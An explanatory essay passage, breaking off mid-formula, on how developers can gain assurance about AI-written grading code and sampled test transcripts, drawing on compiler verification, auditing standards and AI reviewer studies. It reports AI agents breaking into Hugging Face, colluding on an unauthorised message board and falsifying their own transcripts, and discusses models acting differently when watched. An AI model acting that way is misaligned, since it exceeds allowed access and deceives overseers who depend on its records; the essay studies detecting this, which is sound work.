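To qualify KCG, its makers had to provide evidence that it would correctly translate any acceptable diagram. It can be easier to check each translation as it is produced, as Amir Pnueli, Michael Siegel and Eli Singerman proposed in *Translation Validation* (1998). Each time a compiler runs, a second program tries to show that the output does the same thing as the source code. If it can't, the engineers don't use the output. The second program may sometimes reject a correct translation, which wastes time but isn't dangerous.

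George Necula and Peter Lee used a similar idea for programs from strangers in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (1996). They called it proof-carrying code, and tried it on packet filters, small programs that decide which network messages to accept. It works like this:

1. The computer's owner publishes a safety policy, for example that a filter may read the message but no other memory.
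2. The supplier sends a filter along with a proof that it obeys the policy.
3. A checker on the owner's computer works out from the filter what the supplier needed to prove, and confirms that the proof succeeds.
4. The owner runs the filter only if it passes.

The owner doesn't have to trust the supplier. If an attacker alters the filter before it arrives, either the proof fails or the altered filter still obeys the policy. But a filter that obeys the policy could still let in the wrong messages, because the policy only covers memory.

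Aviation engineers have considered the same choice. *Formal Methods Tool Qualification* (Wagner, Cofer and colleagues, 2017) investigated whether a company could qualify a small checker under DO-330 instead of a model checker, a complicated program that searches for ways a design could break a rule. *Qualification of a Model Checker for Avionics Software Verification* (Wagner, Mebsout and colleagues) reports two case studies from the same project, both using a model checker called Kind 2. In one, the team prepared the documents to qualify Kind 2 itself. In the other, Kind 2 produced a certificate with each result, and a qualified checker verified the certificate. The team found this second approach feasible. It helps most when the model checker changes often, since the small checker can stay the same.

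### CompCert and Csmith

Xavier Leroy described a third approach in *Formal Verification of a Realistic Compiler* (2009). His compiler, CompCert, comes with a machine-checked proof that any program it produces behaves as the source code allows. The proof covers every translation, so nobody has to check each one.

CompCert also uses a small checker when it assigns values to registers, the few storage places where a processor keeps the values it is working on. Two values that the processor needs at the same time can't share a register. A good arrangement for thousands of values is hard to find but easy to check. Suppose a program needs the price, quantity and tax of an order at the same time, and the arrangement puts the price and the tax in register 1. The checker goes through the pairs of values that can't share a register, finds that the price and the tax do, and rejects the arrangement.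 Leroy proved that the checker works, so he didn't have to prove anything about the program that finds arrangements.

Two years later, in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and several ordinary compilers with Csmith, a program that writes random but valid C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the output. If one compiler's version gave a different answer from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong.

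"Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers" reports more than 325 previously unknown bugs found over three years, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two of the most widely used compilers. Every compiler tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others. Programmers had by then relied on GCC for more than twenty years, so anyone who wants to qualify a tool by its record of use should be cautious.

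CompCert did far better. The wrong code that Csmith found came from the front end, which prepares the source code for the later stages and which Leroy's proof didn't yet cover. Another error arose even though the proof was correct, because CompCert's formal description of a PowerPC processor left out a limit on the size of a number in one instruction. After about six years of computer time, Csmith had found no wrong code from the version then in development.

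Csmith couldn't generate programs with some common features, such as decimal arithmetic and text strings, so those six years of testing didn't cover them. Even so, the study is unusually good evidence that machine-checked proof prevents real errors, because the researchers used the same test on compilers with and without it. The engine maker MTU has since adopted CompCert for the control software of emergency generators at nuclear power plants, and used the proof as part of its case for qualification (Kästner and colleagues, *CompCert*, 2018).

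### A language model against the four conditions

Whatever the industry, people who qualify a tool rely on four things: a written specification of correct output, a fixed version, a known range of inputs and repeatable behaviour. The mathematician and software engineer Bagnara, in *The Qualification of Software Tools in Safety-Related Devel*, lists what a user of ISO 26262 must settle at the start, including the tool's identity, configuration, use and operating environment. DO-178B, the predecessor of DO-178C, allowed companies to qualify only deterministic tools, which give the same output whenever they receive the same input in the same environment. Here is how KCG and a language model compare:

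| Condition | KCG | A language model that writes grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Written specification of correct output | A manual defines what each diagram means | Only the prompt |
| Fixed version | Numbered releases | Possible |
| Known range of inputs | Rejects diagrams that break its rules | Accepts any text |
| Repeatable behaviour | Users can regenerate the sample code and compare it with the original | Possible with some work |

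The developer can easily keep one version of its own model, but it would also have to keep the prompt, the settings and any software the model can use unchanged, since changing any of them could change the code the model writes. The harder problem is that the qualification would soon be out of date. Ansys' 2023 handbook covers version 6.6.2 of KCG and still cites a 2016 manual for version 6.6 of the accompanying compiler tests. A company can recover the cost of TQL-1 qualification over that many years, but an AI developer may want to replace its model within months.

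Repeatability is mostly an engineering problem. For *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of Thinking Machines Lab asked a language model 1,000 times to talk about the physicist Richard Feynman, at a setting where it should always choose the most likely next word. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were the same for the first 102 tokens (words or pieces of words), then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The answers differed because servers process requests in batches of varying size, which changes the order in which they add numbers, and rounding makes the result depend on that order. Rewriting the calculations to avoid this made all 1,000 answers identical.

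But an engineer can't infer much about a model's answer to the next prompt from identical answers to one prompt. If KCG translates an addition correctly in one diagram, its requirements and tests give good reason to expect it to do so in another. With a language model, rewording the prompt or renaming a file could produce a noticeably different program. The range of inputs is also almost unlimited, because the model may read all of the developer's existing code before writing any. A developer could narrow the range by using a standard form for every request, but the text people put into the form would still vary.

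The lack of a specification is the most serious obstacle, though it does not affect every task. Bun's old program served as a specification for the new one, but a request for code that recognises escape attempts has no such reference, so neither the developer nor an assessor can say exactly which outputs would count as errors. Freezing the model and making its output perfectly repeatable would not supply the missing specification.

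### Regulators and recent research

Regulators have paid more attention to AI inside finished systems than to AI that helps build them. In November 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency published its first regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI in aviation, Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07, which is mainly about machine learning in the systems that people operate. However, TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI that ISO and IEC published in January 2024, has separate categories for AI that runs in a safety system and AI used only to develop one.

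The UK nuclear regulator's 2026 guidance is closer to the developer's situation, because it makes companies responsible for whatever AI contributes to a safety case. The company must therefore justify the output itself, regardless of the model's record. The FAA's circular is a little more flexible, since it describes one acceptable method and allows for others. A company could propose a new way to qualify a language model, but it would have to persuade the regulator that the evidence was as good.

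Some researchers have avoided the problem by asking language models for proofs as well as code. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025), by Bursuc and colleagues, contains 12,504 formal specifications. For each one, a model has to write a program and prove that it meets the specification, and a trusted checker decides whether the model has succeeded. Models available at the time succeeded on 82% of the specifications in a language called Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Newer models would probably do better, since success on an earlier set of Dafny problems had risen from 68% to 96% in a year.

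The model succeeds 27% of the time, and the checker rejects the other 73%, so the developer loses time and computing power but doesn't end up with faulty code. That success rate would be far too low if nobody checked the output. With the checker, the model needs no qualification, but people still have to read the specifications, and somebody has to be able to write them.

### Three options for 500,000 lines

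The developer could read the code, qualify the language model that wrote it, or check what the code does by some independent means.

Reading the code takes about 3,300 hours, so the developer would need 53 people to finish in two weeks. The readers would learn how the tests work and could explain this to the assessor. They would also miss some errors, and would have to reread any code the language model later rewrote.

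**Qualifying the language model** would be slower still. Suppose the 500,000 lines consist of 10,000 functions of 50 lines each. To expect less than one faulty function, the developer needs an error rate below 1 in 10,000. Showing this by testing at the usual 95% confidence level requires the model to write about 30,000 similar functions without a fault, and somebody has to confirm that each one is correct. If people do this by reading, they will need 10,000 hours to read the 1.5 million lines.

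This could eventually be worth the effort. Claude wrote more than a million lines for Bun in 11 days, so a busy developer might soon get 1.5 million lines out of the qualified version. But one faulty function among the 30,000 would spoil the result, and a language model is very likely to produce at least one. The developer would also need a definition of "faulty", and it doesn't have one for grading code.

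How a developer can check the output independently depends on the part of the code. The developer can often specify correct behaviour for the part that sets up the tests. For example, a proof checker could confirm that the network filter blocks all messages except those to one server. A separate computer could record all network traffic, and a short script could confirm that 200,000 runs produced 200,000 transcripts.

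For the part that grades the results, the developer could borrow the method behind Csmith and have a second team write another grader. Both graders would then process all 200,000 transcripts, and people would read only those on which they disagreed. The following hours are invented:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Write a definition of an escape attempt | 100 |
| Prepare 500 transcripts with known answers, at 30 minutes each | 250 |
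| Write the second grader | 200 |
| Read 600 transcripts on which the graders disagree, at 5 minutes each | 50 |
| Total | 600 |

This is less than a fifth of the time it takes to read the code, and every transcript gets two automated checks. This option is the best of the three if the second grader is reliable enough. According to Pothon's summary of DO-330, engineers who use a qualified tool to check an unqualified one should ask whether the qualified tool checks everything that needs checking, whether they have set it up correctly, whether one mistake could affect both tools, and whether the unqualified tool could interfere with the qualified one. For AI-written code, the last question includes whether the language model can edit the second grader or its test transcripts.

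The risk of a shared mistake is the hardest to remove. Yang and colleagues never saw most of their compilers agree on the same wrong answer. But John Knight and Nancy Leveson did find shared failures in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from one specification, without working together. At least two versions failed on 1,255 of a million test inputs, far more than if their failures had been independent. On two inputs, eight versions failed.

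The second team should therefore use a different language model, and preferably shouldn't see the first grader's code. Even then, both graders would follow the same definition of an escape attempt. If the people who wrote that definition never considered agents that cooperate across tests, both graders would label the 40 runs with shared notes as untidy output, and nobody would read those runs because the graders agreed.

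## Whether a sample can stand for evidence too large to read

The developer can guard against mistakes that both graders make by also having people read randomly chosen transcripts, regardless of how the graders labelled them. Reading a random sample of 3,000 takes 250 hours at 5 minutes each, and the sample has a 45% chance of including at least one of the 40 runs with shared notes.

### What a clean sample rules out

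Suppose 1% of the transcripts in a very large collection are bad, meaning that each records an escape attempt. One transcript chosen at random is good with probability 0.99, two are both good with probability 0.99 × 0.99, and n are all good with probability 0.99^n. In every other case, the sample includes at least one bad transcript. If a fraction p of the collection is bad, then:

chance that n random transcripts include a bad one = 1 − (1 − p)^n

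If 1% of transcripts are bad, people have to read a random sample of 299 to have a 95% chance of including a bad one, and 2,995 if only 0.1% are bad.

The developer can also use the formula when the readers find nothing bad. When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), which is about 5% when pn equals 3. So if n random transcripts contain none that are bad, the developer can say with 95% confidence that less than about 3/n of the collection is bad. Statisticians call this the rule of three. The 95% describes how often the method works. If the bad fraction were 3/n or more, a sample of that size would contain no bad transcripts at most one time in twenty.

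A clean sample of 3,000 therefore puts the limit at 0.1%, which is 200 of the developer's 200,000 transcripts. Here is what samples of other sizes could show:

| Transcripts read at random | Hours | What a clean sample rules out, with 95% confidence | Chance of including a bad one if exactly 20 are bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 25 | 2,000 or more bad transcripts | 3% |
| 3,000 | 250 | 200 or more | 26% |
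| 27,800 | 2,300 | 20 or more | 95% |
| 190,000 | 15,800 | Even one | Almost 100% |

If the developer needs to know that there was no escape attempt at all, sampling saves only 5% of the reading.

The table also assumes that readers recognise every bad transcript they see. If they spot only 60%, the chance that they find at least one of the 20 in a sample of 3,000 falls from 26% to 17%. To get back to a 95% chance, they would have to read about 46,000 transcripts, which would take almost 3,900 hours.

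The size of the collection barely affects the rate of bad transcripts that a sample can rule out, but the number that could remain grows with the collection. If Anthropic's staff read 3,000 random transcripts from the 50 million or more that its agents produce each week and found nothing bad, the limit would again be 0.1%. But 0.1% of 50 million is 50,000 transcripts a week. The 50 or so transcripts that people at Anthropic actually receive can't support such a limit, because software picks them for urgency.

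### What financial auditors do

Auditors have long signed opinions on accounts without examining every transaction. The US standard for audits of public companies, PCAOB's *AS 2315*, justifies this by comparing the cost and time of examining everything with the harm that a wrong conclusion could do. If the comparison doesn't justify accepting some uncertainty, which the standard says is seldom the case, "the only alternative is to examine all of the data".

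The international standard, ISA 530, requires that every item in the population have a chance of selection. The UK edition, FRC's *ISA (UK) 530* (2025), defines sampling risk as the risk that the auditor would have reached a different conclusion by applying the same procedure to the whole population. This can lead the auditor to investigate an error that isn't there, which wastes time, or to pass accounts that are materially wrong. The Irish edition, IAASA's *ISA (Ireland) 530* (2022), likewise treats the second mistake as more serious, because it is more likely to lead to an inappropriate audit opinion.

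A larger sample reduces sampling risk but not non-sampling risk, which covers every other reason for a wrong conclusion. For example, an auditor might examine a false invoice and not recognise that it is false. The PCAOB also gives the example of an auditor who writes to customers to confirm the debts recorded in a company's books. Writing to every customer on the list still wouldn't reveal debts missing from the books. The developer's readers would have the same problem with an escape attempt that left no trace in any transcript.

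Auditors decide beforehand how much error they can accept, rather than trying to find every error. The limit is set so that the accounts won't be materially wrong, meaning wrong enough to matter to the people who use them. In one of the PCAOB's examples, the auditor examines every twentieth item in a list of 1,000 and finds overstatements of $3,000. Multiplying by 20 gives an estimated overstatement of $60,000 for the whole list. In another example, the auditor can accept an error of $50,000 in an account of $1 million. If the total error estimated from the sample is $10,000, the auditor can be reasonably comfortable, but an estimate close to $50,000 would leave too high a risk that the true error exceeds the limit.

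When auditors test a control, such as a rule that a manager must approve each payment, they count failures instead of dollars. Under the US standard, an auditor who finds no failures among 60 payments can conclude that the failure rate is probably below 5%. The rule of three gives the same limit, since 3/60 is 5%. An auditor who finds two failures may have to conclude that the risk is too high.

Auditors also individually examine any item for which they can't justify sampling risk, such as one large enough to make the accounts materially wrong by itself. They may divide the rest into groups of similar items and sample each group separately, which is called stratified sampling. In the FRC's example, 20% of the items make up 90% of an account's value, so an auditor may concentrate on those. But a sample from that group supports a conclusion only about that group, so the auditor needs other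 evidence about the remaining 10% of the value, unless it is too small to matter.

The developer could use two of the auditors' rules straight away. If an auditor can't check a selected item, perhaps because the paperwork is lost, and no suitable alternative check exists, the FRC requires the auditor to count it as an error. A transcript that breaks off halfway would then count against the developer. And if several errors share a feature, such as location or period, the auditor may examine every item with that feature. A reader who found one run with notes in a shared folder could do the same by searching for the folder's name, and would probably find the other 39.

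The sample is usually only part of the auditor's evidence. The PCAOB illustrates this with a formula that multiplies the chances that each safeguard misses a material error. Suppose the auditor wants an overall risk of 5%, the company's own controls miss half of such errors, and the auditor's other checks miss 30% of those. The sample can then have a 33% chance of missing an error that gets past both, because 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.33 is about 0.05. It can therefore be much smaller than if it had to provide all the assurance. However, the calculation assumes that non-sampling risk is negligible and that the risks are independent, so a developer couldn't use it if its other checks all relied on the same grading code.

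### When one event is too many

An error rate of 0.1% would be excellent for most company accounts, because errors in accounts can be measured in money, many are small, and the auditor can examine the largest items one by one. If 200 invoices are each wrong by $50, the total error is at most $10,000. The developer can't calculate a similar upper limit on the harm from 200 escape attempts, and transcripts have no equivalent of an invoice total that it could use to choose which ones to examine individually.

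Attempting to escape is different from escaping, much as auditors distinguish a payment that nobody approved from an improper one. The 200 attempts would have happened in a sealed test environment and might have harmed nobody, but they matter for what they suggest about later use. If the model keeps attempting to escape at the same rate over a million more runs, it will try about 1,000 times. Even if the barriers stop 999 of every 1,000 attempts, one will succeed on average.

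Aviation engineers met this problem decades ago. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) discuss the requirement that some equipment on passenger aircraft have less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. They calculate that even at exactly this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, and each adds to the risk.

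Testing alone can't show that software meets such a requirement. By the rule of three, engineers would need 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing 1,000 copies at once would still take about 340 years.

Finding and fixing faults doesn't solve this problem. Littlewood and Strigini analysed the testing of a military-style command and control system, estimating the time to the next failure after every ten or so failures. Between the 40th and 130th failures, that expected time grew by a factor of 3.7, while total testing time grew by a factor of 11.7. Frequent faults tend to show up first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period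 without failures to become confident in the repair. An AI developer that retrains its model after finding an escape attempt faces the same problem.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA reached a similar conclusion in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most safety-critical software but recognises that such testing can hardly demonstrate extremely high reliability.

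Faster computers now let engineers run far more tests in simulation. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that this has moved the limits, and say they never proposed a fixed number beyond which testing is useless. But as the number of tests grows, other doubts become more important, such as whether engineers can trust the software that runs the tests and the rule that decides whether each test passed. In the developer's case, that rule is the grading code. If there is a 1% chance that the code can't detect a common kind of escape attempt, another million tests won't make the developer more than 99% confident that such attempts are rare.

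Littlewood and Strigini defend asking for the probability of failure from design faults, because the uncertainty exists whether or not anyone puts a number on it. Some engineers they respect think this is a mistake, because people will waste effort on the figures and then deceive themselves with them. Littlewood and Strigini think the calculation is useful even if it gives little reason for confidence before a system goes into service. The people in charge can then decline to use the system or openly accept a higher risk, at least at first, instead of stretching the evidence.

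### When a random sample misleads

If people choose transcripts truly at random, the limit of 200 bad ones holds for the 200,000 transcripts, however they relate to one another, but not necessarily for anything else. Suppose the developer made its transcripts by running 400 test scenarios 500 times each, and the model tries to escape only in certain kinds of scenario. The 200,000 transcripts then cover only 400 situations. Even if someone read every transcript and found nothing, the rule of three could only show that the share of dangerous scenarios is below 3/400, or 0.75%. That also assumes the 400 scenarios were a random selection of the situations the model will face, and nobody knows how to make such a selection. Littlewood and Strigini warn that reliability depends on the environment, so engineers can't use tests in one environment to predict reliability in another.

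Readers who save time by choosing whole scenarios are more likely to miss bad transcripts, because transcripts from the same scenario are related. Suppose the model tries to escape in all 500 runs of 4 of the 400 scenarios, so that 2,000 transcripts are bad. A random sample of 3,000 transcripts would almost certainly include some of them. If readers instead picked 6 scenarios at random and read every run, they would also read 3,000 transcripts but would have only a 6% chance of finding a bad one.

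On the other hand, reviewers may be able to notice some kinds of harm only by reading related transcripts together. Suppose one agent leaves a note and another agent, in a later run, reads it and acts on it. Either transcript might look harmless without the other. A random sample of 3,000 has a 1.5% chance of including any given transcript, but only about a 1 in 4,400 chance of including both transcripts in a given pair. If the 40 runs with shared notes formed 20 such pairs, the chance of sampling a complete pair would still be under 0.5%.

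The developer could improve the odds by grouping runs that used the same folder or server and sampling whole groups at random. Readers would then see each note and its effects together. But somebody must first think of the connection, so runs that communicated by an unexpected route would end up in different groups.

Sampling also assumes that the model behaves the same whether or not people will read the transcript. If the model can detect that people always read the first day's transcripts, it might behave well only on that day. The developer can largely prevent this by choosing the sample after the runs have finished, using unpredictable random numbers, so that the model can't detect which runs people will read. The model may still behave differently in tests than in ordinary use, and no method of choosing test transcripts would reveal that.

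Random sampling doesn't protect against false records either. If an agent can alter its own transcripts, an assessor may read the transcript of a run in which it misbehaved and see nothing wrong. Auditors face a similar problem when a company forges its invoices, and the PCAOB says that discovering fraud ordinarily has broader implications than discovering an error. Finding one falsified transcript should likewise make an assessor doubt the others, including those in a sample that seemed clean.

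### Filtering before people read

Reading at random wastes most of the readers' time when bad transcripts are rare, so developers have software choose what people read. Anthropic selects about 50 transcripts a week this way. Suppose a language model flags 1,000 of the developer's 200,000 transcripts, and people spend 83 hours reading them all and find 20 escape attempts. A random sample that took the same time to read would probably have included none of the 20.

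The readers know a lot about the filter's false alarms, because they have seen all 980. They know nothing about its misses, because any misses would be among the 199,000 transcripts it didn't flag. The flagged transcripts would look the same whether the filter caught every escape attempt or one in a hundred.

To estimate how many escape attempts the filter missed, people have to read a random sample of the transcripts it did not flag. If they read 3,000 and find no escape attempts, up to about 200 could remain, so the filter might have caught only 20 of 220, or 9%. Even to show with 95% confidence that it caught at least half, they would have to read about 26,500 unflagged transcripts without finding an attempt, which would take 2,200 hours.

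Hiding 300 transcripts of known escape attempts among the others takes much less work. If the filter flags all 300, the developer can be 95% confident that it misses less than 1% of attempts like those. But the 300 can include only the kinds of attempt that the people preparing them have thought of. The developer therefore needs a random sample as well, because it may contain something nobody imagined.

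Many filters give each transcript a score, and the developer could use it as auditors use the value of an invoice. In this example, people read all the transcripts with high scores and a random sample of the others, 4,000 altogether:

| Suspicion score | Transcripts | Transcripts that people read | Escape attempts that could remain if the sample is clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1,000 | 1,000 | None |
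| Medium | 19,000 | 1,500 | About 36 |
| Low | 180,000 | 1,500 | About 360 |

If the scores are at all accurate, people will find more escape attempts this way than by choosing 4,000 transcripts at random. But a random sample of 4,000 with no bad transcripts in it would have put an upper bound of about 150 on the total number of bad ones. By reading more of the suspicious transcripts, the developer has accepted a weaker guarantee about the ones it considers safe. That trade is sensible when the purpose is to catch and stop attempts, but less so when it is to support a safety case's claim that there are almost none.

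### Six days at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how outsiders tried to find out what the agents had done. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and roughly 700 of the agents had joined the attack.

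Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked from the message board's roughly 63,000 messages and 6,000 files, and from about 1,300 transcripts. Each transcript recorded one agent's actions and reasoning, and many ran to millions of tokens. A transcript of 2 million tokens contains about 1.5 million words, which would take 100 hours to read at 250 words a minute. If that were the average length, reading all 1,300 once would take 79 person-years.

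The investigators divided the reading like this:

| Reader | What they read |
|---|---|
| The three investigators | Many of the messages, and selected passages from many of the transcripts |
| AI agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | Every part of every transcript, in twelve separate searches for particular kinds of behaviour |

AI agents usually chose the passages that people read, though the investigators also read some chosen at random and some that OpenAI's researchers suggested. In each of the twelve searches, GPT-5.6 Sol listed the most relevant entries, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other agents then studied the highest-rated entries and a random selection of the rest, and wrote reports. The computing would have cost about $400,000 at OpenAI's usual prices, but OpenAI provided it free.

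Filtering reduced the material enormously, but the reports still came to well over a thousand pages, so the three investigators couldn't read all of them either. For three of the searches, including one for agents that had evaded security checks, METR says it didn't have time to read and incorporate much of the final analysis.

### How a sample of 100 exposed a gap

Random sampling was most clearly useful when METR checked whether it had the right transcripts. OpenAI had at first supplied about 285, which its staff found by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face. The investigators took 100 random messages from the board and had an AI agent look for the transcript each came from. Fifteen concerned the attack, and the agent could trace only three of those fifteen. A more thorough search by OpenAI later traced six.

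Fifteen messages are too few for a precise estimate, so OpenAI repeated the test with 2,000 random messages. About 300 clearly concerned the attack, and OpenAI traced a quarter of those to the 285 transcripts. Allowing for matches that the search had missed, it concluded that the transcripts held roughly 30% of the relevant activity, which it could not have learned by reading them more carefully.

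OpenAI then provided about 1,200 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. OpenAI had selected them with a much simpler rule, similar to one METR had proposed, that picked out agents that had used the message board. In a new random sample of 100 messages, the AI agent found the exact action that had produced 93 and the probable author of another six, and failed completely on one. METR concluded that the agents in its collection were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. With one failure in 100, the sample by itself rules out a gap of more than about 4.7%, so it only just supports 95%.

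The test worked well because its question was narrow and had a checkable answer, and because the investigators could check the transcripts against a separate list of messages. It couldn't detect communication outside that list, and agents had exchanged some information elsewhere, though METR thinks this was a small share of the total. Most transcripts were also missing some activity, so METR estimates that it had a little over 90% of what the agents did on the board.

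### The limits that METR stated

METR describes its AI assistants as "often-unreliable". One left out a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, its summary of a deceptive and malicious act didn't make clear that the act was either. METR expects that it missed other errors, and it is less confident in its account of this incident than in its accounts of simpler ones that people can investigate by hand.

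The search for agents that had tampered with their own transcripts shows how hard it is to measure what a filter misses. Many agents wrongly believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol found at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, in which an agent had successfully falsified something. The examples people saw were all small experiments. An earlier search for deception had missed this behaviour entirely, and the later one missed several cases the investigators already knew about, including one by the agent that had started the message board. METR therefore expects the true share to be somewhat higher than 7%, but doesn't say by how much.

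The investigators also couldn't rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied to them. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on that model, and those agents had cooperated with others in activity they knew was forbidden. METR noticed no lies in the analysis but wasn't confident that it would have detected one.

With more time, people could have estimated the miss rate by closely reading a random sample of the transcripts in which the search had found no tampering. If they had found none in 60 transcripts, the rule of three would have given an upper bound of 5% on the missed share. At 100 hours per transcript, reading 60 would take 6,000 hours. Three people working 12 hours a day for six days have 216 hours, enough for two transcripts. They could have sampled short passages instead, but METR found that messages and snippets of reasoning were hard to interpret without much of the surrounding context.

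## Whether AI reviewers can replace or support human reading

An assessor can use AI on a safety case in two ways. People can accept the AI's verdict instead of reading the case, but the verdict is only as reliable as the AI. Or the AI can explain the case and its faults so that people can judge for themselves, which is useful only if they judge better with the explanation than without it. METR's investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol in both ways.

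### AI verdicts on safety cases

Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Judges*, asked four language models to review four published cases, for an infusion pump, a car's lane management system, part of a self-driving system and a messaging server. The models applied four criteria from the GSN standard, from whether a reader can follow the argument to whether anything defeats it. The researchers tried three kinds of prompt and ran everything five times, which gave 960 reviews. A member of the team then scored each review for informativeness, coherence and usefulness, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). The average scores were:

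| Model | Plain request | With step-by-step instructions | With instructions and an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.92 | 2.02 | 1.95 |
| GPT-4.1 | 3.07 | 2.19 | 2.19 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.32 | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| GPT-4o | 3.59 | 2.33 | 2.49 |

Usefulness lagged behind the other two qualities. Even DeepSeek-R1 with an example averaged only about 2.7 for it.

The researchers already knew that two of the cases contained duplicated labels and claims with no support beneath them. The models usually found at least half of the duplicates but sometimes missed the unsupported claims. In the infusion pump case, two claims had the label G3. DeepSeek-R1 correctly flagged the one about giving too much of the drug, which had no support. Gemini also flagged the other G3, which did have support. A short script could find every duplicate and every unsupported claim, so it would be a better tool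 for that job than a language model.

The models also disagreed about how good the cases were. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was between −0.16 and 0.15. A developer could therefore choose a model that rated its case highly. Yu and colleagues conclude that language models can help human reviewers but can't yet replace them. All four models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. But the study had no answer key, so it doesn't show what share of serious flaws these models missed.

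Human experts find it hard to agree on what makes a good criticism. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, analysed 171 AI-written defeaters for a car's cruise control and for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider. Two experts had scored how well each defeater stated what the flaw was, where it was and why it mattered. Their agreement, on a similar scale, ranged from −0.02 to 0.44. The experts gave most defeaters high marks, which makes it harder to agree more often than chance. Rohlinger and colleagues trained a program to do the scoring, using the defeaters on which the experts agreed. The program can reproduce the experts' shared opinion, but this doesn't show the opinion is right.

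A large number of weak defeaters could even do harm. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns about "confidence-inflating" defeaters and recommends recording the reasons for dismissing each one. Suppose an AI system raises 1,000 objections to the developer's case and its authors answer them all. The manager will see a case that has survived 1,000 challenges, even if none of them concerned the shared folder.

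### AI-written cases

There is also little evidence that AI systems can write good safety cases. Graydon and Lehman (2025), in *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments*, surveyed 14 works for NASA and found that none had shown that its approach works. In one, a language model fully identified more than half of the defeaters that people had listed for 58 propositions about the Large Hadron Collider. But the examples in such studies came from papers published before the models' training ended, so the models might have been repeating their training data. Graydon and Lehman also note that supervising an AI author is a different task from writing, and that nobody knows how well people do it. They suggest comparing AI tools with a cheaper alternative, giving people a checklist of common defeaters.

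In *LLM-Based Safety Case Generation for Baidu Apollo*, Odu, Belle and Wang used an LLM to write a safety case for self-driving software. Rohlinger and colleagues summarise the paper as finding the output "relatively good" but still in need of human intervention before anyone uses it to certify a critical system.

The nuclear industry may provide a more realistic test. The US regulator spent over 250,000 staff hours reviewing a single application, for the NuScale reactor. In *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis*, Sinha Roy, Petrovic and colleagues (2026) plan to have a Microsoft tool write the preliminary safety analysis for a reactor test facility that already has an approved one. Independent experts will compare the two documents, and government staff will later conduct a mock review of an AI-written version in a different format.

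The plan contains no results yet. The team will choose the tool's source material using the approved document and the people who wrote it, so the trial won't test whether the tool can identify which information matters, and that is much of what makes a safety analysis hard to write. A successful mock review would also show only that officials would accept the document, and officials accepted the flawed Nimrod safety case.

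### What AI reviewers add to human ones

The best evidence on AI criticism comes from scientific papers. For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers, some by the journals' human reviewers and some by AI agents that could read the papers' data and code. The scientists judged whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported:

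| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer of each paper | 79.1% | 36.2% |

About a quarter of the AI reviewers' criticisms were ones that no human reviewer had made, and most of those were correct. This strongly supports adding an AI reviewer but is weaker support for removing the human ones, because the three AI reviewers together made only 46% of the criticisms that a human reviewer made. Some of that difference is normal, since a second human reviewer repeated only 26% of the first one's criticisms. But the AI reviewers also tended to lose track of material spread across long papers and supplementary files, and the developer's evidence is far longer than any paper.

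People also need time to check an AI reviewer's criticisms. If the reviewer made one criticism of each of the developer's 400 claims, and a person spent 15 minutes on each criticism, checking them would take 100 hours, as long as reading the claims. This could still be worthwhile, because the person would be examining a specific possible fault rather than hoping to notice one.

### When two reviewers miss the same flaw

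A developer that doesn't trust one AI reviewer might add a second. Suppose the safety case has 200 flaws and each reviewer misses 10% of them. The first misses 20. If the second reviewer's mistakes are independent of the first's, it will miss about 2 of those 20. But if the two tend to miss the same flaws, the second might miss 10 of them. Together, the reviewers miss about 1% of the flaws in the first scenario and 5% in the second, even though each misses 10% on its own in both.

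If each reviewer misses a fraction m of the flaws, and r is the correlation between their mistakes, then:

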